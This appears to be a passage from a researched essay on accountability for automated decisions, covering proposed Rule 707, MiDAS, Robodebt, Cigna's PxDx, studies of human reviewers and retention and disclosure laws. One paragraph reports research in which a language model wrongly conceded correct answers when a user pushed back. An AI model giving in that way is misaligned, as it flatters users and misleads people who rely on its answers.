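In a speech published on Parallel Parliament, Baroness Kidron quoted ministers of both main parties giving the same reason for caution: almost every criminal case involves a computer, and proving that each one worked would delay trials. That is a fair objection to a blanket rule, but it has much less force against a rule limited to conclusions that software has calculated and a defendant disputes. Such a rule would not cover an ordinary text message. In the March debate, Kidron asked the more difficult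 question of how a person harmed by a glitch could make a case "without having proper access to the system". Abolishing the presumption that computers work correctly would not provide that access.

### Proposed Rule 707

American federal courts have no single presumption like the English one, but their rules have a gap that may let a party offer a machine's analysis without meeting the standard for expert testimony. A committee of judges, lawyers and professors has tried to close it. Under Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, an expert may testify only if the judge finds it more likely than not that the testimony will help the jury, rests on enough data, uses reliable methods and applies them reliably. Suppose a lender accused of discrimination offers an AI system's analysis of its own loans, and the only witness is an employee who ran the system. The employee gives no expert opinion,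 so the lender can argue that Rule 702 does not apply.

Proposed Rule 707 would apply the four requirements of Rule 702 to the output itself. According to the text in CABA's *Proposed “AI Evidence” Rule*, it would cover "machine-generated evidence" that a party offers without an expert and that would have to satisfy Rule 702 if it came from a witness. It would exempt "simple scientific instruments".

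Supporters say the gap is already a problem. Law360's *Key Details To Know As Judiciary Rules Face Decisive Votes* reports warnings from civil and criminal litigators that judges are accepting AI evidence at face value. But a witness quoted in the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules' *Evidence Rules Hearing* (2026) called the situation improbable, because a lawyer would take a large risk by offering such technical evidence without an expert.

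In *WLF Counsels Rejection of Proposed New Federal Evidentiary Rule for AI* (2026), the Washington Legal Foundation raised almost the opposite worry, that the rule would encourage unreliable evidence. A lawyer who now hires an expert might read the rule as permission to do without one, which would leave the other side nobody to cross-examine. The American Association for Justice, an association of trial lawyers, objected in *Proposed Rule 707 Machine Generated Evidence* (2026) that the rule was too broad. The foundation's formal comment made a similar objection to the word "machine", which taken literally covers a computer printout. Roth suggested "computer-generated conclusions" instead, and Law360 describes her advice as especially influential.

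The committee received more than 70 written comments. On May 7, 2026, it decided not to advance draft Federal Rule of Evidence 707, and Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated that no version could take effect for more than three years. Proskauer's *Machine-Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules* reports that in June the committee above it sent the proposal back for revision and further study. Lexvisio's *Federal Rules Committee Still Reviewing AI Expert Witnesses* (2026) said the committee had scheduled the next step, a conference with technical experts, for October 15. Utah's legislature had already adopted its own Rule 707 on machine-generated evidence, which the Utah Courts' *Rules of Evidence* (2026) list as effective from March 6, 2026.

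The federal rule would be worth having with Roth's wording, since a program's opinion should not face an easier test than a person's. But it would have done little for the people in the other cases. It would not entitle anyone to see source code or run a program. A court might well treat a Horizon balance as an ordinary business record rather than the kind of conclusion an expert would give, and then the rule would not apply. Benefit hearings generally do not follow the Federal Rules of Evidence.

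### Putting questions to a language model

Unlike a breath tester, a language model can answer a lawyer's questions. Suppose the man with the car loan gets the lender to let his lawyer question the model that put his income at $3,150. The lawyer gives the same version of the model the original prompt, the bank statements and its answer, and asks why it left out the Friday deposits. The model will reply immediately and probably well.

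The model kept nothing from the original run, so its reply is a new explanation based on the documents the lawyer provides, much like one a second loan officer would give after reading the file. If the lawyer leaves out the page from the lender's policy manual, the model can still explain the figure without indicating that anything is missing.

The usual technique of cross-examination also works badly. Lawyers ask leading questions ("You ignored those deposits, didn't you?") because a truthful witness will resist a false suggestion, but language models often accept one. In 2023, Mrinank Sharma and colleagues at Anthropic challenged models' correct answers with remarks such as "I don't think that's right", and Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of the questions. Current models are probably much less likely to give in, but a concession from one is still poor evidence unless the lawyer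 also suggests the opposite and the model rejects it. A court also cannot punish a model for perjury.

By these standards, questioning a model is not cross-examination, but there is still a reasonable case for doing it. When the same model reads the same text, it repeats nearly the same calculations that led to the original answer. A lawyer questioning the model is therefore closer to the original decision than one questioning a different loan officer, and arguably closer than one questioning the original officer a year later. The tests of written reasoning give grounds to doubt that a model can report on those calculations, but there is some evidence of limited self-knowledge. In 2024, Felix Binder and colleagues trained language models to predict their own behavior in hypothetical situations, and found that a model did this better than a second model trained on the same examples of the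 first one's behavior. The advantage held for simple tasks and disappeared on more complex ones.

The lawyer can ask some useful questions that do not depend on the model's self-knowledge, such as what "regular income" means and whether weekly wages from a second employer would qualify. Like questions to an expert about method, these concern how the model interprets a term in general, and it may well interpret the term the same way each time. If it answers ten times that only a main employer's salary counts, the lawyer has found a probable error that could affect many applicants.

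The lawyer can also use the model's answers to decide what to test. If an answer is that the model left out the deposits because the policy page excludes "casual work", the lawyer can delete that phrase and replay the decision several times. A higher income figure in the replays would be evidence for the man whether or not the model's explanation was accurate.

A lender should not be able to offer an interview with the model instead of the saved record or a human witness. Somebody chose the policy page, wrote the prompt and decided to rely on the answer, and a lawyer can question that person under oath.

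## Who answers for the decision

The mother in New York received a letter signed by a supervisor. She therefore knew whom to ask about the decision, the hearing officer had a possible witness, and the department had somebody to discipline if the decision proved reckless. A supervisor with many letters to sign may have signed them all unread, but that supervisor had the file and could have refused to sign, and could not easily deny either fact. The name on a computer-generated letter may guarantee much less, since the person it names may never have opened the file.

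### Cause, blame, liability and answering

Suppose the payroll clerk at a mother's employer sends the welfare office's agent the wages of another woman with the same name, so the agent stops the mother's payment. The question "Who was responsible?" could then mean any of four things.

The clerk helped to *cause* the stoppage, since it would not have happened without the mix-up. The manager who let the agent stop payments without checking for such mix-ups is *responsible*, meaning that she deserves blame, because she could have foreseen and prevented the problem. The department is *liable*, meaning that it must restore the money whether or not anyone there was at fault. The commissioner has to *answer* for what happened by explaining it to a court or a legislature and facing the consequences, even if the commissioner took office a week after the payment stopped. Bovens's definition of accountability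 covers only this duty to answer.

In the paper office, one supervisor could fill almost all of these roles, though not liability. Software spreads them across more people and companies, and three terms describe what can then go wrong.

The philosopher Andreas Matthias introduced the term "responsibility gap" in 2004. He was writing about machines that keep learning after they leave the factory, so that neither the maker nor the operator can predict what they will do. He argued that if people deserve blame only for what they can control, then nobody deserves blame for some of the harm these machines cause.

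The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame for the failures of a system they barely control. The name comes from the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. The human operator absorbs the blame, which protects the technology and the company behind it. The subpostmasters who had to repay Horizon's imaginary shortfalls are a clear example.

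The term "accountability sink" comes from Dan Davies's book *The Unaccountability Machine* (2024). An organisation creates one when it hands a decision over to a rule or procedure, so that the employee a customer can reach has no power to change the decision, and the manager who has that power never hears the complaint. This can happen without a computer. In one of Davies's examples, airline staff in Amsterdam put more than 400 live squirrels through a shredder in 1999 because the animals had arrived without import papers.

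In the mother's case, there is a responsibility gap if nobody could have foreseen the mix-up. If the department punishes the caseworker whose account the agent was using, the caseworker is a moral crumple zone. If the mother phones and the caseworker says that the computer stopped the payment and only the computer can restart it, that is an accountability sink. Matthias's claim about the gap concerns what people deserve, and evidence about what they could have foreseen may refute it. The sink comes from how the office is set up, and the department could remove it tomorrow by letting the caseworker restart payments.

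### Michigan's fraud findings

In October 2013 Michigan's unemployment agency began letting a new $47 million program, MiDAS, decide on its own whether people who had drawn benefits were guilty of fraud. The agency was under financial pressure and had owed the federal government $3.8 billion in 2010, according to the University of Michigan's Ford School (2024). MiDAS looked for mismatches between what workers and employers had reported, then sent the worker a questionnaire, often to an online account the worker no longer checked. It treated a failure to respond as fraud, and the penalty could be four times the disputed amount.

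By mid-2015 the system had flagged 53,633 cases of fraud. Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) reports that the state re-examined some of them and found 93% wrong. InsuranceNewsNet's *Suit settled over false fraud claims against Michigan's jobless* explains that this often-quoted figure covers only findings that no human had reviewed. Robert Charette described a later, fuller review in *IEEE Spectrum* in 2018. In that review, 85% of the 40,195 findings the program had made alone were wrong, or about 34,000, as were 44% of another 22,589 in which staff had played some part.

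Cases that involved staff had far fewer errors than cases that didn't, although the two groups may also have differed in other ways. Staff still helped to accuse innocent people in more than four in ten of the cases they worked on.

Bridge Michigan followed one of the accused, a Ford worker named Jason Doss. The agency had been taking a quarter of his pay for nearly two years, more than $14,000 in all. On January 11, 2017, a federal judge ordered the agency to suspend collection against thousands of workers. The agency still took $212.57 from Doss on January 17 and more over the next two weeks, so even a forum with the power to impose consequences could not stop the deductions quickly.

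Michigan agreed in 2022 to pay $20 million after its highest court held that the victims could get compensation, according to Michigan Public (2022). Only people whose pay or property the state first seized on or after March 9, 2015, qualified. They numbered about 8,100 of some 40,000 accused, according to the AI Incident Database, which collects news reports. The settlement therefore averaged roughly $2,500 per qualifying person before legal fees, and about four out of five of the accused received nothing from it.

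### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2015 to 2019, was based on one arithmetic mistake. People on benefits reported their income every fortnight, and each payment depended on that fortnight's income. The scheme instead took a person's annual income from the tax office and spread it evenly across the fortnights.

Suppose a student earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lost the job, claimed benefits for the other half and truthfully reported no income:

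actual income for the year: 13 × A$2,000 = A$26,000
averaged income: A$26,000 ÷ 26 = A$1,000 a fortnight

The program would treat the student as having hidden A$1,000 of income in each fortnight on benefits, and would send a bill. The student then had to find payslips that might be years old. The fault was in the rule, and a perfect audit trail of the data would not have shown it because both input figures were true.

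The New Daily (2023) reports that the government wrongly recovered more than A$750 million from 381,000 people under Robodebt, and that the responsible minister put the number of victims at 433,000. A royal commission led by Catherine Holmes, a former chief justice of Queensland, reported in July 2023. Prime Minister Albanese, in *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*, quotes the commission's description of Robodebt as "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal".

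Officials had known of the legal problem from the start, because government lawyers advised in 2014 that averaging alone did not satisfy the law. The proposal to Cabinet omitted this advice and indicated that no new legislation was needed. In 2018 an outside law firm gave the social services department draft advice that the method was unlawful, and the department never had it finalised. Leaving the advice as a draft made it easier to disown, and had much the same effect as the National Security Council's use of the telephone.

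The *Report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* counts 115 witnesses and over 958,000 documents from the government. Yet direct evidence of what had happened was "so lacking", according to *Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*, that Commissioner Holmes had to piece the story together from e-mails and briefing papers. One of her 57 recommendations was that the public service set standards for documenting important decisions and discussions.

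In a sealed chapter, she named the people she was referring for possible prosecution or other action. Australia's anti-corruption watchdog later found that a former deputy secretary had engaged in corrupt conduct by misleading the national ombudsman in 2017, and it cleared Scott Morrison, the minister who had taken the proposal to Cabinet. Canberra Daily reports that the watchdog referred nobody for charges, partly because a criminal court could not have admitted key statements from its investigation. An inquiry that compels people to answer may make it harder to punish them, and Oliver North's conviction was overturned for a related reason. In 2025 the government agreed to pay victims a further A$475 million, which is funded by taxpayers, including the victims.

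### A doctor's signature at 1.2 seconds a claim

Unlike Michigan and Australia, which had taken people out of the decision, the American health insurer Cigna kept doctors involved. Its PxDx process (short for "procedure to diagnosis") checks whether a patient's diagnosis is on the list of conditions for which Cigna covers a given test or treatment. If the diagnosis is not on the list, a Cigna doctor signs the denial.

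The news organisation ProPublica reported in March 2023 that the doctors had denied more than 300,000 claims this way over two months of 2022, according to Becker's *Cigna sued following ProPublica report on unreviewed batches of denied claims*. They spent 100 hours in total, an average of 1.2 seconds per claim, which is too short to open a patient's file, let alone read it. Courthouse News adds that one doctor denied as many as 60,000 claims in a month, which would have taken 20 hours at that average speed.

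Cigna has replied that PxDx is a simple, industry-standard way to speed up payment for common, fairly cheap procedures, and that "it is not powered by AI or an algorithm", as InsuranceNewsNet's *Plaintiff drops out of lawsuit accusing Cigna of improperly rejecting claims* quotes it. Matching a code against a list is an algorithm in the ordinary sense of the word, but the label matters little. The doctor's signature adds nothing if the list decides the claim, and otherwise it represents a medical judgment that nobody had time to make.

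No court has decided whether the practice was lawful. At the end of March 2025, Judge Dale Drozd let part of a proposed class action in California go ahead. He dismissed three plaintiffs whose claims, according to Cigna, had never gone through PxDx. Bloomberg Government's *Cigna Automated Claims Denial Lawsuit Gets Court’s Go-Ahead* (2025) says he also dismissed the claims for denied benefits but allowed the plaintiffs to rewrite them. The parties' *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026), filed in August 2026, reports that Cigna had handed over nearly 2.1 million pages and that lawyers had questioned several of its employees. It mentions a trial date of November 30, 2027, more than five years after the denials. Because the patients had the doctors' names, they had people to question, but only after years of litigation.

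### Green's case against human review

Laws and company policies usually respond to failures like these by requiring a human to review the software's output. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2021) surveyed 41 such policies from around the world. Some restrict decisions made "solely" by software, some require that a person keep discretion, and some demand "meaningful" oversight. Green argues that all three kinds assume people can oversee software effectively, when the evidence suggests they mostly can't.

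People tend to defer to automated advice even when they have evidence against it, and training reduces this habit but doesn't eliminate it. When people overrule the advice, they often make the result worse. Judges in several American jurisdictions, for example, frequently overrode recommendations to release defendants, and were harsher on Black defendants than on white defendants with the same score. Explaining the advice doesn't reliably help, and in some experiments it led people to trust wrong recommendations more.

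Green also argues that review makes faulty systems look acceptable. Wisconsin's highest court let judges use the COMPAS score in sentencing because they could always disregard it, and it upheld the sentence under appeal because the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green points out that there is no reason to use a score that must never change a sentence.

Review also shifts blame to people lower in the organization, a general pattern for which Green cites Elish. After Detroit police arrested a Black man based on a false facial recognition match, the police chief said that "it wasn't facial recognition that failed. What failed was a horrible investigation." The department disciplined the detective and the commanding officer. Green accepts that they could have investigated more carefully, but the chief had said that the system was wrong 96% of the time, and the department's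 leaders had chosen to use it.

Before adopting an algorithm, he would require an agency to justify its use in writing, provide evidence that the people who are to oversee it can do so, and obtain public approval. This puts the burden on the people who choose the system. It would also be slow, and an agency determined to adopt a program could presumably commission a favorable study.

Green may be too pessimistic about reviewers. He cites an evaluation in which child-welfare staff in Pennsylvania overrode many of an algorithm's errors. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on judges, describes a study in which some judges did better than the algorithm because they used information it lacked. But an institution seldom knows which of its reviewers are good. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026) cites a study of 15 firms in which managers who overrode a hiring test more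 often made worse hires.

### Newer experiments

*Why do experts miss AI's errors?* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2026) reports an experiment in which 1,339 Greek teachers each regraded one student's exercise. The sheet showed which of the five answers were right, so the fair grade was easy to work out. It also showed an earlier grade of 5 out of 10, which the researchers attributed to either a colleague or an AI. The fair grade was 8 in half the cases and 2 in the other half.

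When the earlier grade was too harsh, the teachers' own grades differed from the fair grade by 1.39 points on average if they thought a colleague had given the earlier one, and by 1.59 if they thought an AI had. The study's regression estimates a somewhat larger difference between the two groups, of 0.30 points, or 22%. When the earlier grade was too generous, it made no detectable difference whether teachers thought it came from a colleague or an AI. Most of the teachers' error was unrelated to AI, since they also made large errors when they thought a colleague had given the earlier grade. But the extra error affected the students whose first grade was unfairly low. If benefits staff behave in the same way, review will be least effective at correcting wrongful refusals.

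Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, had 2,784 people check figures that an AI had supposedly copied from companies' emissions reports. Participants caught 82% of the errors that looked like slips, such as swapped digits, but only 31% of those that took an understanding of the reporting rules to recognise. Similarly, a reviewer in Colorado would have been more likely to notice a mistyped date than a wrong definition of homelessness. A bonus for the most accurate participants made no difference. Participants who were skeptical of AI did better than those who liked it.

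Some participants had to type in the right figure whenever they rejected the AI's. They rejected fewer wrong figures than the other participants, but also fewer correct ones, so they were no less accurate overall (68% against 66%). Even so, an office that asks reviewers to write a justification only when they disagree with the software risks discouraging them from disagreeing.

Experience in the job may not help much either. In a European Commission experiment, personnel and banking professionals from Italy and Germany followed a discriminatory AI as readily as a fair one, according to the EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025). In interviews and workshops, professionals often put the company's interests ahead of fairness. *BiasLab* (2026) cites another hiring experiment in which people chose a racially biased AI's preferred candidates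 up to 90% of the time, though they favored no group when they chose without it.

### What a reviewer needs

*From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* concludes that having a human reviewer is weak evidence that a decision was properly checked unless the reviewer has the time, authority and information to correct the system. The case of the loan officer who confirmed the decision to refuse the man a loan shows what each of these would involve.

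Reviewers need enough time to check a decision, but having that time does little to guarantee a good review. In the emissions experiment, time spent had almost no simple correlation with accuracy, although slower participants were more accurate after Beck and colleagues adjusted for other differences. Requiring at least five minutes per loan would prevent the kind of rapid sign-off seen at Cigna, but the officer could still spend that time looking only at the 8.3% figure.

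To use the time well, the officer needs the man's bank statements as well as the model's estimate of $3,150. The order in which the officer sees them also matters. Green cites experiments in which people used an algorithm better if they had formed a preliminary view before seeing its suggestion. An officer who first estimated the income from the statements would probably have asked about the Friday deposits.

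An officer's authority to overrule a model depends partly on what happens to officers who use it. TechDispatch (2025), published by the EU's data protection supervisor, lists "the human operator has the power to decide" among common wrong assumptions. An officer who can overrule the model in theory, but has to explain every exception to a manager with a daily quota, will soon stop making exceptions.

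Finally, the lender should record each disagreement and its outcome. If officers have confirmed 10,000 refusals in a row, either the software is nearly perfect or the officers aren't checking it. The lender can find out which by slipping in cases with known mistakes and counting how many the officers catch. It should also check cases that officers would not normally see. *Beyond accuracy* (2026) points out that oversight depends partly on which outputs reach a reviewer, and if a program refers only the cases it is unsure about, reviewers will never see the mistakes it makes with confidence.

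The hearing officer of 1975 had most of these advantages, and also heard from a mother who knew the facts and wanted the mistake found. A reviewer at a lender usually has only the software's output to go on.

### A letter that nobody had decided to send

The Federal Court of Australia's *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018) raises the possibility that an office can send a decision that does not legally exist. Joseph Pintarich owed A$1,156,787.72 in tax debt, of which about A$335,000 was interest. His accountant asked the tax office to cancel the interest. A tax officer discussed this with both men, then typed some details into a computer template. The program produced a letter dated December 8, 2014, which the officer did not read before it went out.

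According to the letter, the tax office would accept a lump sum of A$839,115.43 by January 30, and this "payout figure" included interest. Pintarich showed the letter to his bank, borrowed the money and paid on time. The tax office later said it had never decided about the interest and he still owed most of it. In 2016 it cancelled only a small part of the interest.

All three judges agreed that the letter, read naturally, meant the lump sum would settle the whole debt. Justices Moshinsky and Derrington nevertheless ruled for the tax office. In their view, an official decides to cancel interest only by thinking the matter through to a conclusion and then expressing it outwardly. The letter could count as the outward expression, but nobody had reached the conclusion. The officer had noted at the time that Pintarich should pay the tax itself while the office considered the interest, and he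 mistakenly thought he lacked the authority to cancel so much. The majority conceded that the result might seem unfair, but thought the situation unlikely to arise often.

Justice Kerr, dissenting, thought the issue would arise more often. He wrote that the expectation that a human mind lies behind each decision was "rapidly becoming an artefact of the past". He would have asked whether the letter came out of the office's normal practice and whether people outside the office would take it for a decision. If the officer had dictated a letter, a typist's error had changed its meaning, and the officer had signed it unread, he argued, nobody would doubt that the office had made a decision. He saw no difference here, and thought officials should not be able to disown a letter by pointing to what they had privately meant.

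The majority's position has some merit. The officer really had put off the question, and under a different rule a badly worded template could cost the public about A$318,000 on one tax bill. But the majority's rule is troubling when applied to software that decides alone. If no person reaches a conclusion, an agency could argue that a favorable letter does not bind it, and a person with an unfavorable letter might have no decision to challenge in court. The majority did not go that far, and accepted that its definition might not suit every case. Some Australian statutes avoid the problem by treating a computer's decision as the agency's own. The EU's highest court took a broader view in a 2023 case about a German credit bureau, treating a credit score itself as a decision if lenders rely heavily on it.

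Kerr's test seems better for automated decisions, because it puts the risk of a bad template on the office that chose it. The office could still fix real mistakes, because Australian law sometimes allows an agency to remake a decision that was invalid from the start. Kerr noted that the tax office had chosen not to rely on this.

### Whether somebody is always responsible

MiDAS, Robodebt and PxDx all applied fixed rules that people had written, so none of them fits Matthias's description of a machine that nobody could predict. Anyone who had tried Robodebt's averaging formula on a single seasonal worker would have seen the problem, and the Australian government's lawyers had already warned of another. In such cases the claim that no one is responsible is wrong, and it benefits the people who are responsible.

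Language models and agents are harder to predict, so a gap in responsibility is more plausible with them. The common reply is that whoever deploys a system is always responsible for what it does. A lender that cannot foresee a model's mistakes can still decline to use it or give it less power. The law already holds the keeper of a dangerous animal liable for injuries, even if the keeper took every precaution.

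The reply is right as a rule about who is liable and who must answer for the decision. The man with the car loan cannot find out whether the lender, the software vendor, the AI company or the credit bureau made the mistake, and he should not have to. The lender can compensate him and then recover the cost from whichever supplier was at fault.

A lender can have to answer for a mistake without being to blame for it. Suppose a lender tested an AI company's model carefully, wrote sensible limits into its contract and checked a sample of refusals every week, but the company then changed the model without notice and it wrongly refused a man a loan. The lender still owes him an explanation and perhaps money, but it is hard to say what it should have done differently. As with many accidents, there may be nobody at the lender to blame. The man loses little by that as long as somebody has to correct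 the mistake.

The reply also doesn't identify who inside the institution has to change anything. A department can't be fired or embarrassed at a hearing as an official can, and hundreds of officials may each have contributed a little. One remedy is to name a person responsible for the system as well as for each case. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes a standard under which an outsider must be able to trace a system's behavior to a human who understood it and could influence it. A manager who approved the agent, sees its error rate every month and can switch it off would meet that standard, but a caseworker whose account the agent uses would not, nor would a doctor who spends 1.2 seconds on a case.

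An Australian bill introduced by the independent member of parliament Kate Chaney in September 2026 would require agencies to keep a human accountable for significant automated decisions, according to OPAX's *Automated Decision-Making (Safeguards and Transparency) Bill 2026* (2026). The value of this requirement would depend largely on whom an agency chose. The mother's letter would be most useful if it named the manager who allowed the agent to stop payments on the eleventh day, provided that manager could also restart hers.

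## What current law requires to be kept and disclosed

Few laws in force in December 2026 would require the mother's letter to name that manager. Legislators have mostly required notices, logs and explanations, and several of the best-known requirements have not yet taken effect. So what a rejected applicant can obtain still depends heavily on older laws about data protection, credit and discrimination.

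### The European Union's postponed logs

The EU's AI Act of 2024 applies its main duties to "high-risk" systems, which include programs for hiring, scoring borrowers and deciding who gets public benefits. These systems must be able to log events automatically. Their suppliers must keep the logs they control for at least six months, as Prighter's *Article 19* sets out. AI Act Service Desk's *Article 26* sets out the same minimum for organisations that use the systems, and requires them to tell people when such a system is helping to make decisions about them.

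The act is less clear about what the logs must contain. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12* says the logs are for identifying risks and major changes to the system, and for helping the supplier and the user monitor it, but doesn't include reconstructing one person's case among these purposes. It sets minimum contents only for remote biometric identification systems, such as live facial recognition. The appliedAI Institute points out that the act doesn't specify what data to record, so an employer could perhaps comply with a log that omits the prompt and the pass mark.

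These duties were due to start on August 2, 2026. A week earlier, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) came into force and moved the start to December 2, 2027, mainly because the technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. For high-risk systems built into regulated products, such as medical devices, the duties start in August 2028.

The same regulation exempts many older systems. If a supplier lawfully sells one copy of a hiring program in November 2027, it can keep selling the same model for years without meeting the high-risk rules, as long as it doesn't significantly change the design. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030, but those meant for private employers have no such deadline. This gives suppliers a reason to launch early and put off redesigns.

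Once the AI Act's duties apply, a company that fails to keep its logs can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover. Regulators can demand the logs, and bodies that enforce equality law can request documentation through the regulators. The Act does not give rejected applicants a right to see the logs.

Under the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86*, a person seriously affected by a high-risk system's output can ask the organisation for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The postponement doesn't mention this article, and SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus on AI* confirms that the general start date of August 2, 2026, still holds for anything not postponed.

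The right is formally in force today, but it is hard to see who could use it. It applies only to high-risk systems, and the article that defines them has been postponed. The exemption for older systems also covers the organisations that use them, and every system now on the market counts as older. A court might read the provisions more generously, but an applicant would be unwise to rely on that.

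### What European data protection law already gives

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, is much more useful for now. Anyone can ask an organisation for a copy of the personal data it holds on them, and it must reply within a month, or three months for complex requests. Article 22 restricts decisions that software makes alone and that have legal or similarly serious effects. An organisation may make them only if they are necessary for a contract with the person, a law authorises them or the person has explicitly consented. In the contract and consent cases, the person can put their side, contest the result and demand that a human step in. They are also entitled to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

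Two rulings by the Court of Justice of the European Union settled much of what this means. In the first, a lender had refused a loan because of a score from SCHUFA, Germany's main credit bureau. SCHUFA told the borrower the score and outlined its method, but withheld the weights as a trade secret. It argued that it only supplied a number and that the lender made the decision. In December 2023 the Court held that calculating the score is an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise only the lender would have to explain the decision, and it lacks the necessary information, which SCHUFA holds.

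In the other case, a mobile operator in Austria refused a customer a €10-a-month phone contract after an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet. Lawyers had long disagreed about whether the GDPR contained a right to an explanation. According to AlgoSoc, an adviser to the Court had already argued in the SCHUFA case that people could ask for the reasons for a particular result as well as the method. In February 2025 the Court agreed in substance, ruling that the company must explain, in a form the customer can understand, the procedure and principles it actually applied to her data. A plausible letter from a language model is therefore not enough, and neither is a formula. Telling her how different data would have changed the result might be enough. A company that claims trade secrecy must show the material to a regulator or court, which decides how much the customer may see.

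The GDPR is weak on records of individual decisions. It doesn't require organisations to log each decision, and it requires them to delete personal data once they no longer need it. An organisation must still be able to show that it complied, and one that kept no records risks a fine of up to €20 million or 4% of turnover. A person who was refused a job or loan doesn't get it as a result, though she can claim compensation if she can prove harm.

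These rights may also shrink. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed letting organisations refuse access requests made for purposes other than data protection, which could include a request from an applicant looking for evidence of discrimination. In *Digital Omnibus on AI*, the consultancy usd expects agreement on that part of the Commission's package in the first half of 2027.

Britain has already loosened its version. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, whose rules on automated decisions took effect in February 2026, generally lets organisations make serious decisions by software alone, unless the decisions use sensitive data such as health records. Organisations must still tell people about such a decision, let them respond and contest it, and provide human intervention on request. Software counts as deciding alone if there was no "meaningful human involvement", so a decision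 that a doctor reviewed for 1.2 seconds, as at Cigna, should still fall under the rules. The act sets no minimum period for keeping the record of a decision. British courts need not follow the Dun & Bradstreet ruling, though they can take it into account.

### Credit and federal agencies in the United States

American lenders have to keep fairly good records. Regulation B requires them to keep each application, and any recorded information they used to evaluate it, for 25 months. For the man with the car loan, that should include the $3,150 and the 8.3%. Lenders must also send a refused applicant the principal reasons within 30 days of receiving a complete application, or tell the applicant how to ask for them. The man can get his credit report from the bureau, but he can see the lender's own file only if he sues or a regulator acts.

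A loan applicant has five years to sue for discrimination, nearly three years longer than the lender must keep the file. A lender that knows of a lawsuit or investigation must stop deleting records. But if it has already deleted the file on schedule, a federal judge can't tell the jury to assume the file would have hurt the lender's case, because the rules on lost electronic evidence allow that instruction only when a party meant to deprive the other side of the evidence.

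The White House budget office's memorandum M-25-21, of April 2025, gave federal agencies a year to adopt minimum practices for "high-impact" AI, meaning AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions with serious effects on people. Agencies had to test the AI, write an impact assessment, monitor it, train its operators and give people a way to appeal to a human, or else stop using it. An agency's chief AI officer can waive these practices, and the memorandum gives nobody a right to sue. It doesn't apply to state or local agencies, such as a county welfare office.

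The Federal Records Act covers recorded information in any form, and North's and Poindexter's e-mail counted as records under it. Prompts and outputs that an official uses to decide a case can therefore be federal records, and the agency's retention schedule determines how long it keeps them. People can request them under the Freedom of Information Act, or under the Privacy Act if the records are about them. If an agency destroys them unlawfully, the Archivist can ask the attorney general to act, but this does little to help someone whose appeal is about to be heard.

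### California and Colorado

California police departments must keep an AI's first draft of a report. Outside policing, the state's most useful rule applies to employers. Since October 1, 2025, those with at least five employees have had to keep applications and "automated-decision system data" for four years. That data includes anything that went into or came out of the system, and anything used to customise it for that employer. The definition is broader than any in the AI Act, although it doesn't explicitly include the prompt or the model version. The rule gives applicants no right to see the data.

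From January 1, 2027, separate privacy regulations will require larger businesses that let software make decisions about jobs, loans, housing, education or health care to explain the software's logic and the outcome to a person who asks. People will also be able to opt out in advance or appeal to a human, with exceptions for some hiring tools. The regulations apply only if the software replaces, or substantially replaces, human judgment. To stay outside them, a company needs a reviewer who understands the output, considers it along with other information, and has the authority to change the result. A reviewer needs much the same things to do the job properly, so applicants may still benefit if a company avoids the rules by actually meeting these conditions.

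California also passed laws on outside AI audits in 2026. CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments* reports that, according to the governor's office, the laws set the country's first standards for independent AI audits. An audit may find a fault that affects thousands of people, but a rejected applicant needs to know what happened in their own case.

Colorado's 2024 AI act would have required companies to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination by high-risk systems, but it never took effect. The state delayed its start from February to June 2026, and in April a federal court temporarily blocked enforcement (Scace, 2026, *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law*). On May 14, the governor signed a law replacing it.

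Colorado's new act drops the duty of care, the risk-management programs and the impact assessments, according to the law firm Davis Polk. It concentrates on individual decisions that software "materially influences". Companies will have to keep records for three years and give people notice, a plain-language explanation within 30 days of an adverse outcome, a chance to correct their data and a meaningful human review, according to Particle.news' *Colorado Narrows Its AI Law and Replaces 2024 Rules*. Only the attorney general can enforce the act, and a company first gets 60 days to fix a violation. The Colorado General Assembly's bill, *SB26-189*, created no new right for individuals to sue, but it set out how courts should divide fault between developers and users in discrimination cases under existing law. The final act also voids contract terms that make somebody else pay for a company's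 own discriminatory use of the software, as Holland & Knight (2026) notes.

Colorado's new AI statute is due to take effect on January 1, 2027. Davis Polk says the attorney general has to finish the rules by then, and Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) says a legal challenge by the AI company xAI could delay the start date. The August draft of the rules covers what a company must tell a rejected applicant, who is qualified to review the decision, and which records would prove that the disclosure and review happened, according to Fisher Phillips' *Colorado Releases Proposed Rulebook for AI-Assisted Hiring and Employment Decisions*. The public hearing was set for October 26.

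### Canada and Australia

Canada's 2019 Directive on Automated Decision-Making binds only federal departments, but it covers more of what the old case file held than most of the statutes do. Before using a system, a department must answer a published questionnaire that assigns the system one of four impact levels. At the two highest levels, a human must make the final decision. People refused a benefit or service get an explanation, which is more detailed at higher levels. The department must also keep the right to inspect and test software it buys. An assistant deputy minister, or someone else named by the department's head, is responsible for meeting these requirements.

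Separate privacy regulations require departments to keep, for at least two years, any personal information they have used in a decision, and the person it concerns can ask to see it. A department that ignores the directive faces mostly internal consequences. But a court can set aside a decision if the reasons and the record don't justify it, so a department can lose its case because a record is missing.

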